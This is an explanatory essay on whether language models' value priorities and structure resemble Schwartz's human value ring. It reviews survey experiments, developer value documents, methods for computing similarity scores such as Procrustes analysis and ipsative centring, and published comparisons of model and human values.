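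Chen and Xie's own experiment tested whether people's judgements change when they think about who built the machine. They asked 1,002 American adults to imagine a runaway mine train that will kill the four miners aboard unless someone at the scene diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions.

| Whom participants judged | Said diverting was permissible | Said the train should be diverted |
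|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

(For the engineers, the questions were whether they could permissibly program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.)

Participants judged the repairman and the unexplained robot similarly, and the gap of 5.6 percentage points on the second question could easily be chance. The engineers scored clearly lower than that robot, by 13.4 points. They also scored 7.8 points below the repairman, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that mentioning a machine's designers makes people stricter about it, and weaker evidence that people hold designers to a different standard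 from a person at the scene. Most participants in every group still favoured diverting the train.

Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have disliked turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may have thought that a machine should not make such decisions at all. In about 12 per cent of the written explanations for the programmed robot, participants mainly objected to a machine making the decision, compared with about 8 per cent for the robot without programmers. In earlier work on the trolley dilemma, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that participants judged an AI more harshly than a person, and that their judgements did not depend on which action was taken. Their paper, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, reports three experiments with 626 people.

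None of these differences is enormous, and trolley problems are very unlike the advice people ask chatbots for. Still, a developer who wants the public's view should ask about AI directly, and should probably mention the company behind it, since every real model has one. Schwartz's questionnaire doesn't mention AI or the companies that develop it.

### What developers say they want

The leading AI companies' published documents describe the values suited to a model's role more than they describe the public's values. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to weigh considerations such as people's autonomy, their wellbeing, protection from harm and equal treatment, but it isn't told to give each the weight that the average person does. The January 2026 version also deliberately departs from common human practice on honesty. Many people think it is kind to tell a friend that they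 love a disappointing present, but Claude is supposed to avoid even such white lies.

OpenAI's Model Spec does not aim at an average either, despite Sam Altman's remark to Tucker Carlson. It sets limits within which developers and users may direct the model. The standards in both documents fit the role argument, but the way they are set fits it less well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, whereas each company has the last word on its own document.

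### Values drawn from models' own answers

If models are not like people, Schwartz's categories may not be the best way to describe them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, looked for better ones in text written by models. They used one language model to pick out statements that expressed a value and another to name the value. After removing near-duplicate values, they scored 33 models on the rest, testing each under 21 different prompts to get 693 artificial respondents. They based the scores on the models' answers to open questions rather than on self-ratings. Finally, they grouped values whose scores rose and fell together, settling on five groups.

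| Group | Values that mark it most strongly | Closest of Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Universalism, benevolence |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Stimulation |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Conformity, security |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | None |

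The last column is only a rough comparison by meaning, but it suggests that the human categories partly fit. Four of the five groups look similar to human ones. The exception is rationality, although it is an obvious virtue in a system that answers questions. The groups also form their own ring, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as stimulation conflicts with conformity in people.

Ye and colleagues then checked how well each scheme accounted for the models' scores. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, their five groups reached 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a good fit is at least 0.9, so none of them describes the models well. Schwartz's schemes did slightly better on another standard measure of error. The comparison was uneven, because the individual values came from AI-written text and a program assigned them to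 Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. Some of the structure may also come from the 21 prompts, which were designed to make the models express particular values.

The new groups may have some practical use. A simple formula based on models' scores for these groups picked the safer of two models 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Schwartz's broad groups and 74 per cent for his ten values. These figures varied a lot between tests, so the ranking of the schemes is uncertain. For the role argument, the more interesting result is that higher scores on risk-taking and self-competence, the group that includes achievement and recognition, predicted lower safety. This is only a pattern across models, but it is what one would expect if an assistant were better off without much ambition of its own.

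### Foresight and trust

The main reply to these arguments is that a model whose values had an unfamiliar structure would be harder to predict, because people's usual guesses about which values go together would fail. People might also find such a model hard to trust. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that we would hesitate to let an agent make important decisions for us if we knew it never found any choice hard. A person who felt no difficulty choosing between a career and a dying parent would worry us, whatever she chose.

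This is a good argument against building an assistant that reduces everything to one score, but it doesn't require giving the assistant a human value structure. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe also treats hard choices as hard. And we don't need to know people's private values to predict how they will behave at work. Patients can foresee what a pharmacist will do with a forged prescription without knowing how she feels about tradition or adventure. They rely on her to behave the same way next week. Some evidence suggests that models are similarly steady. Ye and colleagues measured models' values with ordinary psychological prompts and with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and the two sets of results had an average within-model correlation of 0.87.

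People may be wary of trusting AI whatever its value structure. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) summarises earlier research as suggesting that people are generally sceptical about AI in moral matters and prefer human decision-makers. A more human structure would not necessarily earn their trust, since some may object to a machine making moral decisions at all, as some of Chen and Xie's participants did. Trust is also only worth earning if the model's behaviour justifies it.

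A model's behaviour is hard to predict from its role when the role gives no guidance. A model working alone for days on a software project may face situations that nobody foresaw when writing its instructions, such as finding evidence that its employer is defrauding customers. Its response will then depend on its more general values. If those values have a human-like structure, its response might be easier to predict, provided that the structure found in its questionnaire answers carries over to what it does when working alone.

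## How likeness of value structure is computed

Researchers who report that a model's value structure resembles people's usually summarize the resemblance with one number, a structural similarity score. To calculate it, they must decide how to get many sets of answers from a single model and how to compare two tables of correlations. These decisions can change the score a lot. Three common methods give 0.50, 0.57 and 0.98 on the same invented set of answers.

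### From answers to a matrix

The calculation begins in the same way for people and for models.

1. Collect many completed questionnaires. Each human one comes from a different person, and each of the model's comes from a separate run.
2. Average the ratings for each value and centre them. If respondent $p$ gives value $i$ an average rating of $x_{pi}$, and there are $k$ values, the centred score is
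$$z_{pi} = x_{pi} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{pj}$$
3. Correlate every pair of values across the respondents. With $\bar z_i$ as the average centred score for value $i$, the correlation between values $i$ and $j$ is
$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_p (z_{pi}-\bar z_i)(z_{pj}-\bar z_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (z_{pi}-\bar z_i)^2\,\sum_p (z_{pj}-\bar z_j)^2}}$$
4. Compare the resulting matrix with the one for the human reference.

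Rozen and colleagues use all 19 of Schwartz's refined values. Yehudai and colleagues use his original ten, which give 45 correlations to compare, and a shorter questionnaire of 40 portraits. An invented survey that measures only the four broad groups of values has six pairs, few enough to work through by hand.

| Pair | Position on the ring | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change, conservation | Opposite | −0.7 | −0.5 |
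| Self-transcendence, self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Openness to change, self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Conservation, self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Self-transcendence, conservation | Neighbours | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Openness to change, self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Even neighbouring values correlate negatively here. Centring makes each respondent's four scores add up to zero, so when one is higher, the others have to be lower on average.

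The model gets the main oppositions between values right, but it exaggerates the conflict between some neighbouring values. People who put a lot of weight on novelty are hardly less likely than others to put weight on success, but in the model's answers these two values conflict almost as strongly as opposites do.

### Three ways to compare two matrices

The simplest method is to correlate the six human entries with the six model entries. Both columns average −0.33. Subtracting this average leaves −0.37, 0.13 and 0.23 for people and −0.17, 0.23 and −0.07 for the model, with each number occurring twice. The score is

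$$\frac{(-0.37)(-0.17)+(0.13)(0.23)+(0.23)(-0.07)}{\sqrt{(0.37^2+0.13^2+0.23^2)(0.17^2+0.23^2+0.07^2)}} \approx 0.57$$

The calculation should leave out the diagonal of the matrix, where each value has a correlation of 1 with itself. These entries are the same for every respondent group, and including them here would raise the score from 0.57 to 0.95. An appendix by Yehudai and colleagues describes correlating the "vectorized elements" of the two matrices, which, taken literally, includes the diagonal.

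Another method turns each matrix into a map. Multidimensional scaling converts correlations into distances, for example by

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1-r_{ij})}$$

and then looks for points on a plane that are about that far apart. In the human data, opposites should be 1.84 apart and neighbours 1.55 or 1.48. No four points on a plane have exactly these distances, so the map is a compromise. The classical version of the technique puts the four human values at the corners of a rectangle that is nearly square. The model's values form a longer rectangle, with the corners in the same order.

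A map like this has no natural position, orientation or size. Researchers therefore shift, turn, flip and resize the model's map until it fits the human one as closely as possible. They call this Procrustes analysis, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. Let $h_i$ and $m_i$ be the positions of value $i$ on the human and model maps, after centring each map on zero and scaling it so that the squared distances from the centre add up to 1. The leftover disparity and the score are

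$$D = \min_{s,\,Q}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h_i - s\,Q\,m_i\rVert^2, \qquad S = 1 - D$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $s$ changes the size. In the example $D$ is about 0.02, so the model scores 0.98. A slightly long rectangle fits a near-square very well. Flattening the data has also removed part of the difference, because the plane keeps 85 per cent of the variation in the human scores and only 75 per cent of the variation in the model's.

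Rozen and colleagues report the disparity itself, so a smaller number means a closer match. Yehudai and colleagues define their score as one minus the disparity, but they call the figures correlations with human data in the caption of their main results table. Readers therefore can't be sure which calculation produced the figures. In the example, one calculation gives 0.57 and the other gives 0.98.

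The remaining method compares distances directly. Zheng and colleagues apply it to the 9,730 pairs formed by their 140 moral statements. They measure how far apart each pair is for people and for the model, rank both lists of distances and correlate the ranks. In the four-value example, opposites are farthest apart for both people and the model, but the kind of neighbour that comes next differs, and the score is 0.50. Zheng and colleagues also fit one set of positions to the other by Procrustes rotation, but they report the correlation between the fitted positions. Squaring that correlation gives one minus the disparity, so a correlation of 0.4 in their results would be a score of 0.16 on that scale.

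Correlating the entries seems the best default of the three methods because it uses everything in the matrix, whereas a two-dimensional map can hide a fault, as it does here. The map is still useful for locating faults, since a misplaced value is easier to spot in a picture than among 171 correlations.

### What a high score can hide

None of these likeness scores depends on which values matter most. Rozen and colleagues list the average centred scores of the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. Caring for people one is close to comes first, at 0.79, and dominance over others comes last, at −1.40. Suppose a model's answers matched those people's exactly, and someone then raised dominance and lowered caring by two points each in every questionnaire, ignoring the ends of the rating scale. Dominance would average 0.60, tied for second place with freedom of action, and caring would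 average −1.21, second from last, but the model's likeness scores would not change.

The matrix would not change, and this model, which rates power highly, would score a perfect 1 by every method. The two changes cancel out in each respondent's average, so centring does not remove them. Correlations don't register them either, because a correlation depends only on how far scores lie above or below their own average.

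Real groups of people can also have different priorities but a similar value structure, though the contrast is much less drastic. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys to compare older and younger people. They expected older people to be closer to conservation and self-transcendence but to organise their values in the same ring. The ring was largely stable across ages.

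The remedy is to report priorities separately. Rozen and colleagues rank the 19 values by their average score in the model's answers and correlate that ranking with the human one. The power-loving model would do badly on this correlation, though this correlation and the structure score together still don't test whether a model's values are good.

The scores can also be high when the structure is weak. Another model might have correlations of −0.37 for opposites and −0.32 and −0.31 for the two kinds of neighbour. Its values are almost unrelated to one another apart from the effect of centring. Yet these correlations differ from their average in exactly the human pattern, with differences a tenth the size, so correlating the entries gives a score of 1, and the Procrustes score rounds to 1. Measuring the gaps between the model's entries and the human ones would reveal the problem, because they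 average 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.20 of the model that scored 0.57.

### What to compare a score with

A similarity score means little until we know what a model without a human-like structure would get. Part of any resemblance comes from the arithmetic of centring. Each respondent's centred scores add up to zero, so their sum never varies. If all $k$ values have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between different values is $\bar r$, then

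$$0 = \operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\right) = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar r\,\sigma^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average is therefore −0.33 for four values, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for 19, whoever or whatever filled in the questionnaires. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *Factor analysis of ipsative measures*, derive this result for all ipsative scores, meaning scores that add up to the same total for every respondent. They also show that this constraint alone creates artificial oppositions between groups of measures.

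*An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) gives a made-up table in which ten students have scores on three tests and a fourth score that is the same for all of them. After centring, the fourth score varies more than any of the others, because it goes down for students who did well on the tests and up for those who did badly. It also correlates negatively with all three tests, although the original score contained no information about the students.

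Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, give good evidence that Schwartz's ring is not a product of centring. They analysed six samples, the largest with 54,673 European adults, with and without centring. Without centring, 76 to 100 per cent of the correlations were positive, largely because some people rate everything highly, but the maps still supported the ring. Centring made the ring rounder. In the European sample, it reduced the misfit of a perfect circle from 0.101 to 0.045, where 0 is an exact fit.

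(Centring has a cost, too. People with high average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life, so the average that centring removes may partly measure how much people are guided by values at all.)

Shuffling the labels is a good way to find out what score chance would produce. The researcher keeps the model's correlations but reassigns the names of the values at random, so that "tradition" might replace "hedonism", and then computes the score again. Repeating this many times shows how high a model could score if its correlations were equally structured but attached to the wrong values. With four values there are only 24 ways to assign the labels, so the researcher can try them all.

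| Method | Score in the example | Average over all 24 labellings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating the entries, without the diagonal | 0.57 | 0 |
| Correlating the entries, with the diagonal | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One minus the Procrustes disparity | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Correlating ranked distances | 0.50 | 0 |

The score of 0.95 is barely above what meaningless labels give. The Procrustes score can't be negative, so its chance level is well above zero. A third of the labellings do at least as well as the true one by the first three methods, and half do by the last. Four values are too few for any of these scores to be convincing. Ten values have more than 3.6 million possible labellings, so a good match is much less likely by chance.

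Yehudai and colleagues draw 500 answers at random from the simulated population, compute the correlation with the human data, repeat this 100 times and test whether the average correlation differs from zero. If a score's chance level is above zero, passing this test is only weak evidence that the model's value structure resembles that of humans. The test also gets easier to pass with more repetitions, even though they add no new answers from the model.

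Random labels are a minimal baseline, because a language model almost certainly knows that tradition is more like conformity than like hedonism. The wording of the questionnaire is a stricter baseline. Pellert and colleagues traced 55 per cent of human variation to wording, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74, so a model that scores 0.74 on a comparable measure matches the human structure no better than the text of the questions does. Researchers could set an upper limit by comparing one half of the human sample with the other, or one country with another, since a model should not be expected to resemble people more closely than they resemble each other.

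### One model is not a population

All these calculations treat the model's questionnaires as if many respondents had filled them in, but a single assistant that always answers the same way has no correlations to compare.

Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models to sort a set of statements ten times at each of two randomness settings. In five of the 24 combinations of model and setting, the sorts varied too little to calculate a score. They rightly treat these cases as undefined rather than as very high or very low likeness.

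Cases just short of this are more troubling because they do produce a score. At the lowest randomness setting, the ten sorts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.997 with one another, and the model's "value structure" came from the tiny remaining differences. The human structure came from sorts by 35 people from 22 countries, among whom Zheng and colleagues found three distinct outlooks, which they call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. There is no reason to expect random variation in one model's answers to match the ways people disagree, so a model could share the most common human outlook exactly and still get a low score.

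Rerunning a model with the same instructions can also make its answers look steadier than they are. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sort at the lowest randomness setting correlated at only 0.10 with its average sort under the original prompt. This check used only three runs per prompt, but it suggests that wording can affect the answers more than chance does.

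Other researchers create variety on purpose, and what they vary determines what the score measures.

| Design | What differs between questionnaires | What a human-like ring would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | Random choices as the model writes | Random changes in the answers follow the human pattern |
| Names, or ages, jobs and hobbies | The people on the researchers' list | The model expects such people to differ as real people do |
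| Characters the model invents | The model's own idea of a varied cast | Its invented people have coherent values |
| Value prompts | The value that the researchers name | The model knows which other values go with it |
| Several different models | How companies trained them | Products differ from one another as people do |

Rozen and colleagues found that value prompts give the closest match to people. Their analysis of how scores changed with distance around the ring from the value in the prompt helps to explain why. The named value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. On average the scores followed a smooth wave, and five of the six models behaved much the same way.

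A wave of this kind is enough to produce the ring. Suppose a prompt naming one of the four broad groups gives that group a score of 1, its two neighbours 0 and its opposite −1. If each group is named equally often, going round the ring, openness scores 1, 0, −1 and 0 while conservation scores −1, 0, 1 and 0, so their correlation is −1. Self-transcendence scores 0, 1, 0 and −1, which has a correlation of 0 with openness. More generally, if values $i$ and $j$ lie at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ on the ring and the prompts are spread evenly around it, then

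$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

which is a perfect ring. In the invented example it would score 0.99 against the human matrix when the entries are correlated. The model deserves some credit, because the prompt mentions one value and the model has to work out the rest. But the even spread of prompts comes from the researchers. If they had named only openness and conservation, self-transcendence would have scored 0 every time and would have had no correlation with anything.

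Yehudai and colleagues make this choice explicit by mixing answers to ten value prompts in different proportions. If $p_v$ is the share of people whose dominant value is $v$ and $p_0$ is the 53 per cent who have none, one mixture gives the prompt for $v$ a weight of $p_v/(1-p_0)$, which leaves out the people with no dominant value. Another gives it $p_v + p_0/10$, which divides them equally among the ten values. For one of OpenAI's open models, the same ten sets of answers scored between 72 and 79 out of 100, depending on the mixture.

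Prompts may also change more than the values a model expresses. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared a model's internal activity when it expressed a value unprompted with its activity when it was instructed to prioritise that value. The two patterns overlapped only partly. The part found only with instructions made the model more obedient in general, including in translation tasks and in response to prompts designed to get round its safety training. So a ring obtained with value prompts partly reflects how a model follows instructions, and it may not describe the assistant that people use without such prompts.

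### Does the ring exist within one person?

Comparing a population with a single model makes more sense if the human ring also describes individuals. Schwartz's explanation of the ring is about individuals, but a pattern across people need not hold within each of them. For example, fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist who speeds up will probably make more.

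Psychologists have tested this with a method called unfolding, which places people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from the others. Unlike a table of correlations, the map has to fit each person's own ratings. If the values form a ring on it, someone near power will be far from universalism. Borg and Bardi fitted such maps to five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, and a ring appeared in every one, largely in Schwartz's order. This is good evidence that many individuals' priorities follow the ring at a given time, but it doesn't show how a person's priorities change.

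Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, make two distinctions that the usual matrix does not. They distinguish patterns across people from patterns within a person, and general priorities (value traits) from the importance of values in particular actions (value states). Three overlapping samples of 218 to 449 adults completed Schwartz's questionnaire three times, five to seven weeks apart, and reported for a week which values mattered in their everyday actions. All four resulting structures fitted the ring to some degree. Skimina and colleagues argue that the structure within a person's actions captures the theory best.

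Their distinctions show that the usual comparison with a model is flawed, because it matches a structure of general priorities across people with one from repeated runs of a single system. The nearest human equivalent to those runs is one person answering the questionnaire several times over several weeks, but that person's mood and circumstances change in between, while a model's runs may differ only by chance. The comparison is somewhat more reasonable because all four human structures are roughly similar, but they still aren't interchangeable for a model, which may have learned only the pattern across people from its training text.

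Unfolding is a fairer test of a single assistant. A researcher could take the assistant's average value profile, place it on a map made from human answers and see how well it fits. An assistant that gave high scores to both universalism and power would fit badly anywhere on the map. The test needs only one profile, so it would work for a model that never changes its answers. The position on the map would also show the model's priorities.

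Studying what the assistant does would be better still. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 374 people about the values behind 13,873 of their acts in daily life. Developers could record an assistant's choices across thousands of tasks, using the same model with no assigned persona, and check whether choices that serve one value also tend to serve neighbouring values. The variation would then come from the tasks, so researchers would have to choose them carefully. A set of dilemmas that always opposed achievement to benevolence would produce that opposition in any model.

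Researchers can also look for value structure inside a single model, without inventing a population of personas. Han and colleagues took more than 26,000 real users' queries that bore on Schwartz's values and had another model mark which answers expressed each value. For each value, they subtracted the model's average internal activity for answers that did not express it from the average for those that did. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity while it writes makes it express that value more. The relations between the directions for different values matched those that Schwartz's theory predicts. This is more direct evidence about one model than a set of personas gives. But the directions may be similar partly because the values are similar in meaning, so they again need to outperform a baseline based on the values' wording.

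## How close current models come to human value structure

Language models can reproduce the ring-shaped structure of human values fairly well when they play a varied cast of people. When they answer without a role, the resemblance is weak or impossible to calculate. In May 2026, Yehudai and colleagues reported similarities of around 0.8 between people and the characters that models played. In June, Zheng and colleagues reported that none of 12 models scored above about 0.37 when ranking moral statements without a role. These studies tested earlier generations than the leading models of late 2026.

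### Playing a cast of people

Rozen and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they changed only the prompt and kept the questionnaire, models and human data the same. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Newer models have since replaced all six. The table shows the Procrustes disparity, which measures the mismatch between a model's map of the 19 values and the human map, at the lower randomness setting. A disparity of 0 would be a perfect match.

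| Model | Plain question | A name | An age, job and hobby | A character the model invented | A stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 0.23 | None | 0.31 | 0.16 |

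(Gemma 2 27B has no figure for the plain question because its answers on some values never varied, and none for the age, job and hobby because the researchers could not convert its output into scores.)

The worst figures are about what chance would produce. Shuffling the labels on a ring of 19 values would give an average disparity of roughly 0.92, the same as GPT-4's figure for the plain question. That figure may reveal little about GPT-4's priorities, though. At the lower randomness setting, where it was measured, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, and the only planned difference between the plain questionnaires was that half described men and half women. Correlations based on such small differences can be unreliable. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, had a disparity of 0.42 at the lower randomness setting and 0.82 at the higher one.

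When the prompt stated a value, GPT-4's disparity fell to 0.23, and the other five models had even lower disparities. But much of this result comes from the prompts. Naming one value raises the scores of neighbouring values and lowers those of opposing ones, so prompts that name values spread around the ring are enough to produce the ring.

The researchers took that list from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The model itself fills in the other 18 values from a single clue. It does this well, which is good evidence that it has learned which values people tend to hold together, but no evidence that it holds any of them.

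The invented characters are better evidence of what a model can do unaided, because nobody told the model what values to give them. Gemini Pro, for example, invented Emily, who is 25, works in marketing, enjoys her job and is close to her family. The characters GPT-4 invented produced a map almost as close to the human one as the value prompts did, and equally close at the higher randomness setting. The smaller Llama model's characters did much worse. So by 2024 some models could invent a cast of people with coherent values, but this ability varied between models.

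It is unclear where models learned this structure. Earlier studies of newspapers and social media found that the values expressed in the text did not necessarily relate to one another as Schwartz's theory predicts. Rozen and colleagues suggest that people feel strain when their values conflict and gradually resolve it, whereas a text can present both sides of a dilemma without resolving it. However, the earlier studies mostly counted words, and a model that takes context into account may pick up relations that word counts miss. Models could also have learned the structure in post-training.

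### Mixing characters in human proportions

Yehudai and colleagues extended the method to seven models and more than five million questions. The models were Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Anyone can download these models, but several were old by the time the paper appeared, and none was a leading commercial chatbot.

The researchers gave each model prompts for ten values, ran each prompt 100 times, and combined the answers into artificial populations in five ways. These are the average scores across the seven models, out of 100.

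| How the researchers mixed the answers | Average similarity to people |
|---|---|
| More weight to the values on which the model best matched people | 78.8 |
| Equal weight to all ten values | 79.4 |
| Human proportions, leaving out people with no dominant value | 80.9 |
| Human proportions, dividing those people equally among the ten values | 81.8 |
| Human proportions, with answers from the unprompted model standing for those people | 82.8 |

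Human proportions raised scores by at most 3.4 points over equal weights. The choice of model mattered more. Mixtral averaged 86.7 across the five mixtures, compared with 74.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Neither size nor general ability reliably predicted a model's score.

The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are correlations or Procrustes scores (one minus the disparity). Procrustes scores seem more likely, because Rozen and colleagues' disparities for the two Llama 3.1 models convert to scores of 82 and 90, close to the 79 to 83 and 84 to 88 reported in this paper for the closely related Llama 3 models. On that reading, shuffled labels would score about 17 for ten values, so the models are far above chance.

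The success of the last mixture does not show that an unprompted model has a human-like value structure, even though the model's answers make up more than half of the population. Adding any number of identical questionnaires whose scores equal the average of the others would leave every correlation unchanged, so the unprompted answers can be included without adding any structure of their own.

A more demanding test is whether a character's values are related to its choices. Yehudai and colleagues gave the same characters five more questionnaires, measured how strongly each value correlated with each kind of behaviour, and compared the results with the correlations psychologists had found in people. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.78 for a game that sets the player's own gain against a charity's, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.64 for personality. It was weaker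 for the choice of charitable causes, at 0.45, and for helping and sharing, at 0.39. The smaller Llama model showed no match on helping.

These are still answers to questionnaires, so they show only that the characters are consistent on paper. The consistency also depends heavily on naming the value. Some models were given only a character's completed values questionnaire and had to infer what the character cared about. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as it had with the value prompt, but Qwen3-235B's average match with people fell from 0.56 to 0.17. People make such inferences all the time, and a model would need to make them to simulate a real person from only a few facts.

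### Answering without a role

Zheng and colleagues had each model rank all 140 moral statements in a single list, without giving it a character to play. A program then cut the list into nine columns of the same fixed sizes that people had to fill. They then compared each model's map of the statements with one based on how 35 people had sorted them. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The first column of figures gives the average correlation between a model's ten runs.

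| Model | Agreement between runs, lower randomness | Similarity to people, lower randomness | Similarity to people, higher randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
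| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | Undefined | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

These scores are low, especially since the method rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible, which makes even unrelated maps look somewhat alike. On a second measure, which compares the distances between statements without any rotation, the best score was only 0.18. Newer models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the first months of ChatGPT, scored higher than GPT-5.2 at both settings. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, have all released newer generations since.

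The table also shows a problem with the measure. At the lower randomness setting, the three models with the highest similarity are the three whose rankings were least consistent between runs. At the higher setting, the two least consistent models again scored highest. We might expect this because the method builds a model's map from the differences between its runs. If a model's ranking changes substantially between runs, the changes may involve whole groups of related statements and so resemble human disagreement. If only a few positions change, the map is mostly noise. With 12 models, the pattern could be a coincidence, but a developer who trained a model to raise this score might reward inconsistency.

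Zheng and colleagues also correlated each model's average sort with each of the three outlooks they had found among people and kept the highest correlation, a measure that doesn't depend on differences between runs. Across the 24 combinations of model and setting, the typical value was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of 140 statements would seldom correlate above about 0.22, so the typical model's priorities were not much closer to any of the human outlooks than a random order would be.

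That is surprising, given how readily models rank benevolence above power in other studies. The task may be partly responsible, since ranking 140 statements in one go is hard. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave an identical order in every run at both settings, which might reflect firm priorities but might equally reflect a mechanical rule, such as roughly keeping the order the statements were given in. Until someone tests how the same models sort a dozen statements at a time, the low scores are fairly weak evidence that models organise their values differently from people.

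### Priorities beyond any country's average

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared many more models with many more people. Their 106 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey in each of 625 imagined situations, which varied factors such as economic pressure and social rank. The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of some 95,000 survey respondents, into scores for Schwartz's ten original values.

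The respondents were first sorted into five types. The last column of the table gives the distance between each type's average profile and the average for all people.

| Type | Share of respondents | Profile | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | 0.17 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values | 0.50 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | 0.32 |
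| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | 0.32 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | 0.69 |

Most models were far from the human average. GPT-5's distance from it was 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.51, while the models that Zhang and colleagues class as closed-source averaged 0.98. Nine of the 12 closed-source models they list were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type. Smaller open models were more scattered, but their mean distance from the human average was smaller.

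The researchers also compared each model's whole value distribution with each country's, using a distance measure that accounts for both average and spread. The two most different countries were 0.48 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Differences in averages made up nearly 92 per cent of the squared distance, and differences in spread and in the correlations between values made up the rest. The finding therefore mainly concerns which values models prioritise, and it does not show whether their values form a human-like ring.

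Zhang and colleagues overstate the case for some models when they conclude that the models lie outside the range of human diversity. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 from the human average, closer than the average Dynamic Challenger, a type that includes one respondent in ten. A country's average hides the variation among its citizens, so many real people would also look extreme compared with it. A model whose answers cluster tightly is more like one person with firm views than like a country, so it would be fairer to count the individuals with a similar profile.

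The scores also need some caution because five language models assigned the survey questions to values by majority vote. All five counted calling friends very important in one's life towards both stimulation and conformity. Those two values conflict in Schwartz's theory, and caring about friends sounds more like benevolence than either.

The researchers also don't mention centring the scores, so a respondent who rates everything low gets a low score on every value. That may be why a quarter of humanity appears as a "Quiet Conformist" with no strong values. A model that agrees readily with survey statements would get higher scores across the board. Some of the distance between models and people may therefore come from how they use rating scales. One sign of this is that most of the leading models came out closest to a power-loving type, whereas the chatbots that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues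 tested gave power unusually little weight.

### A method for choosing how to change a value

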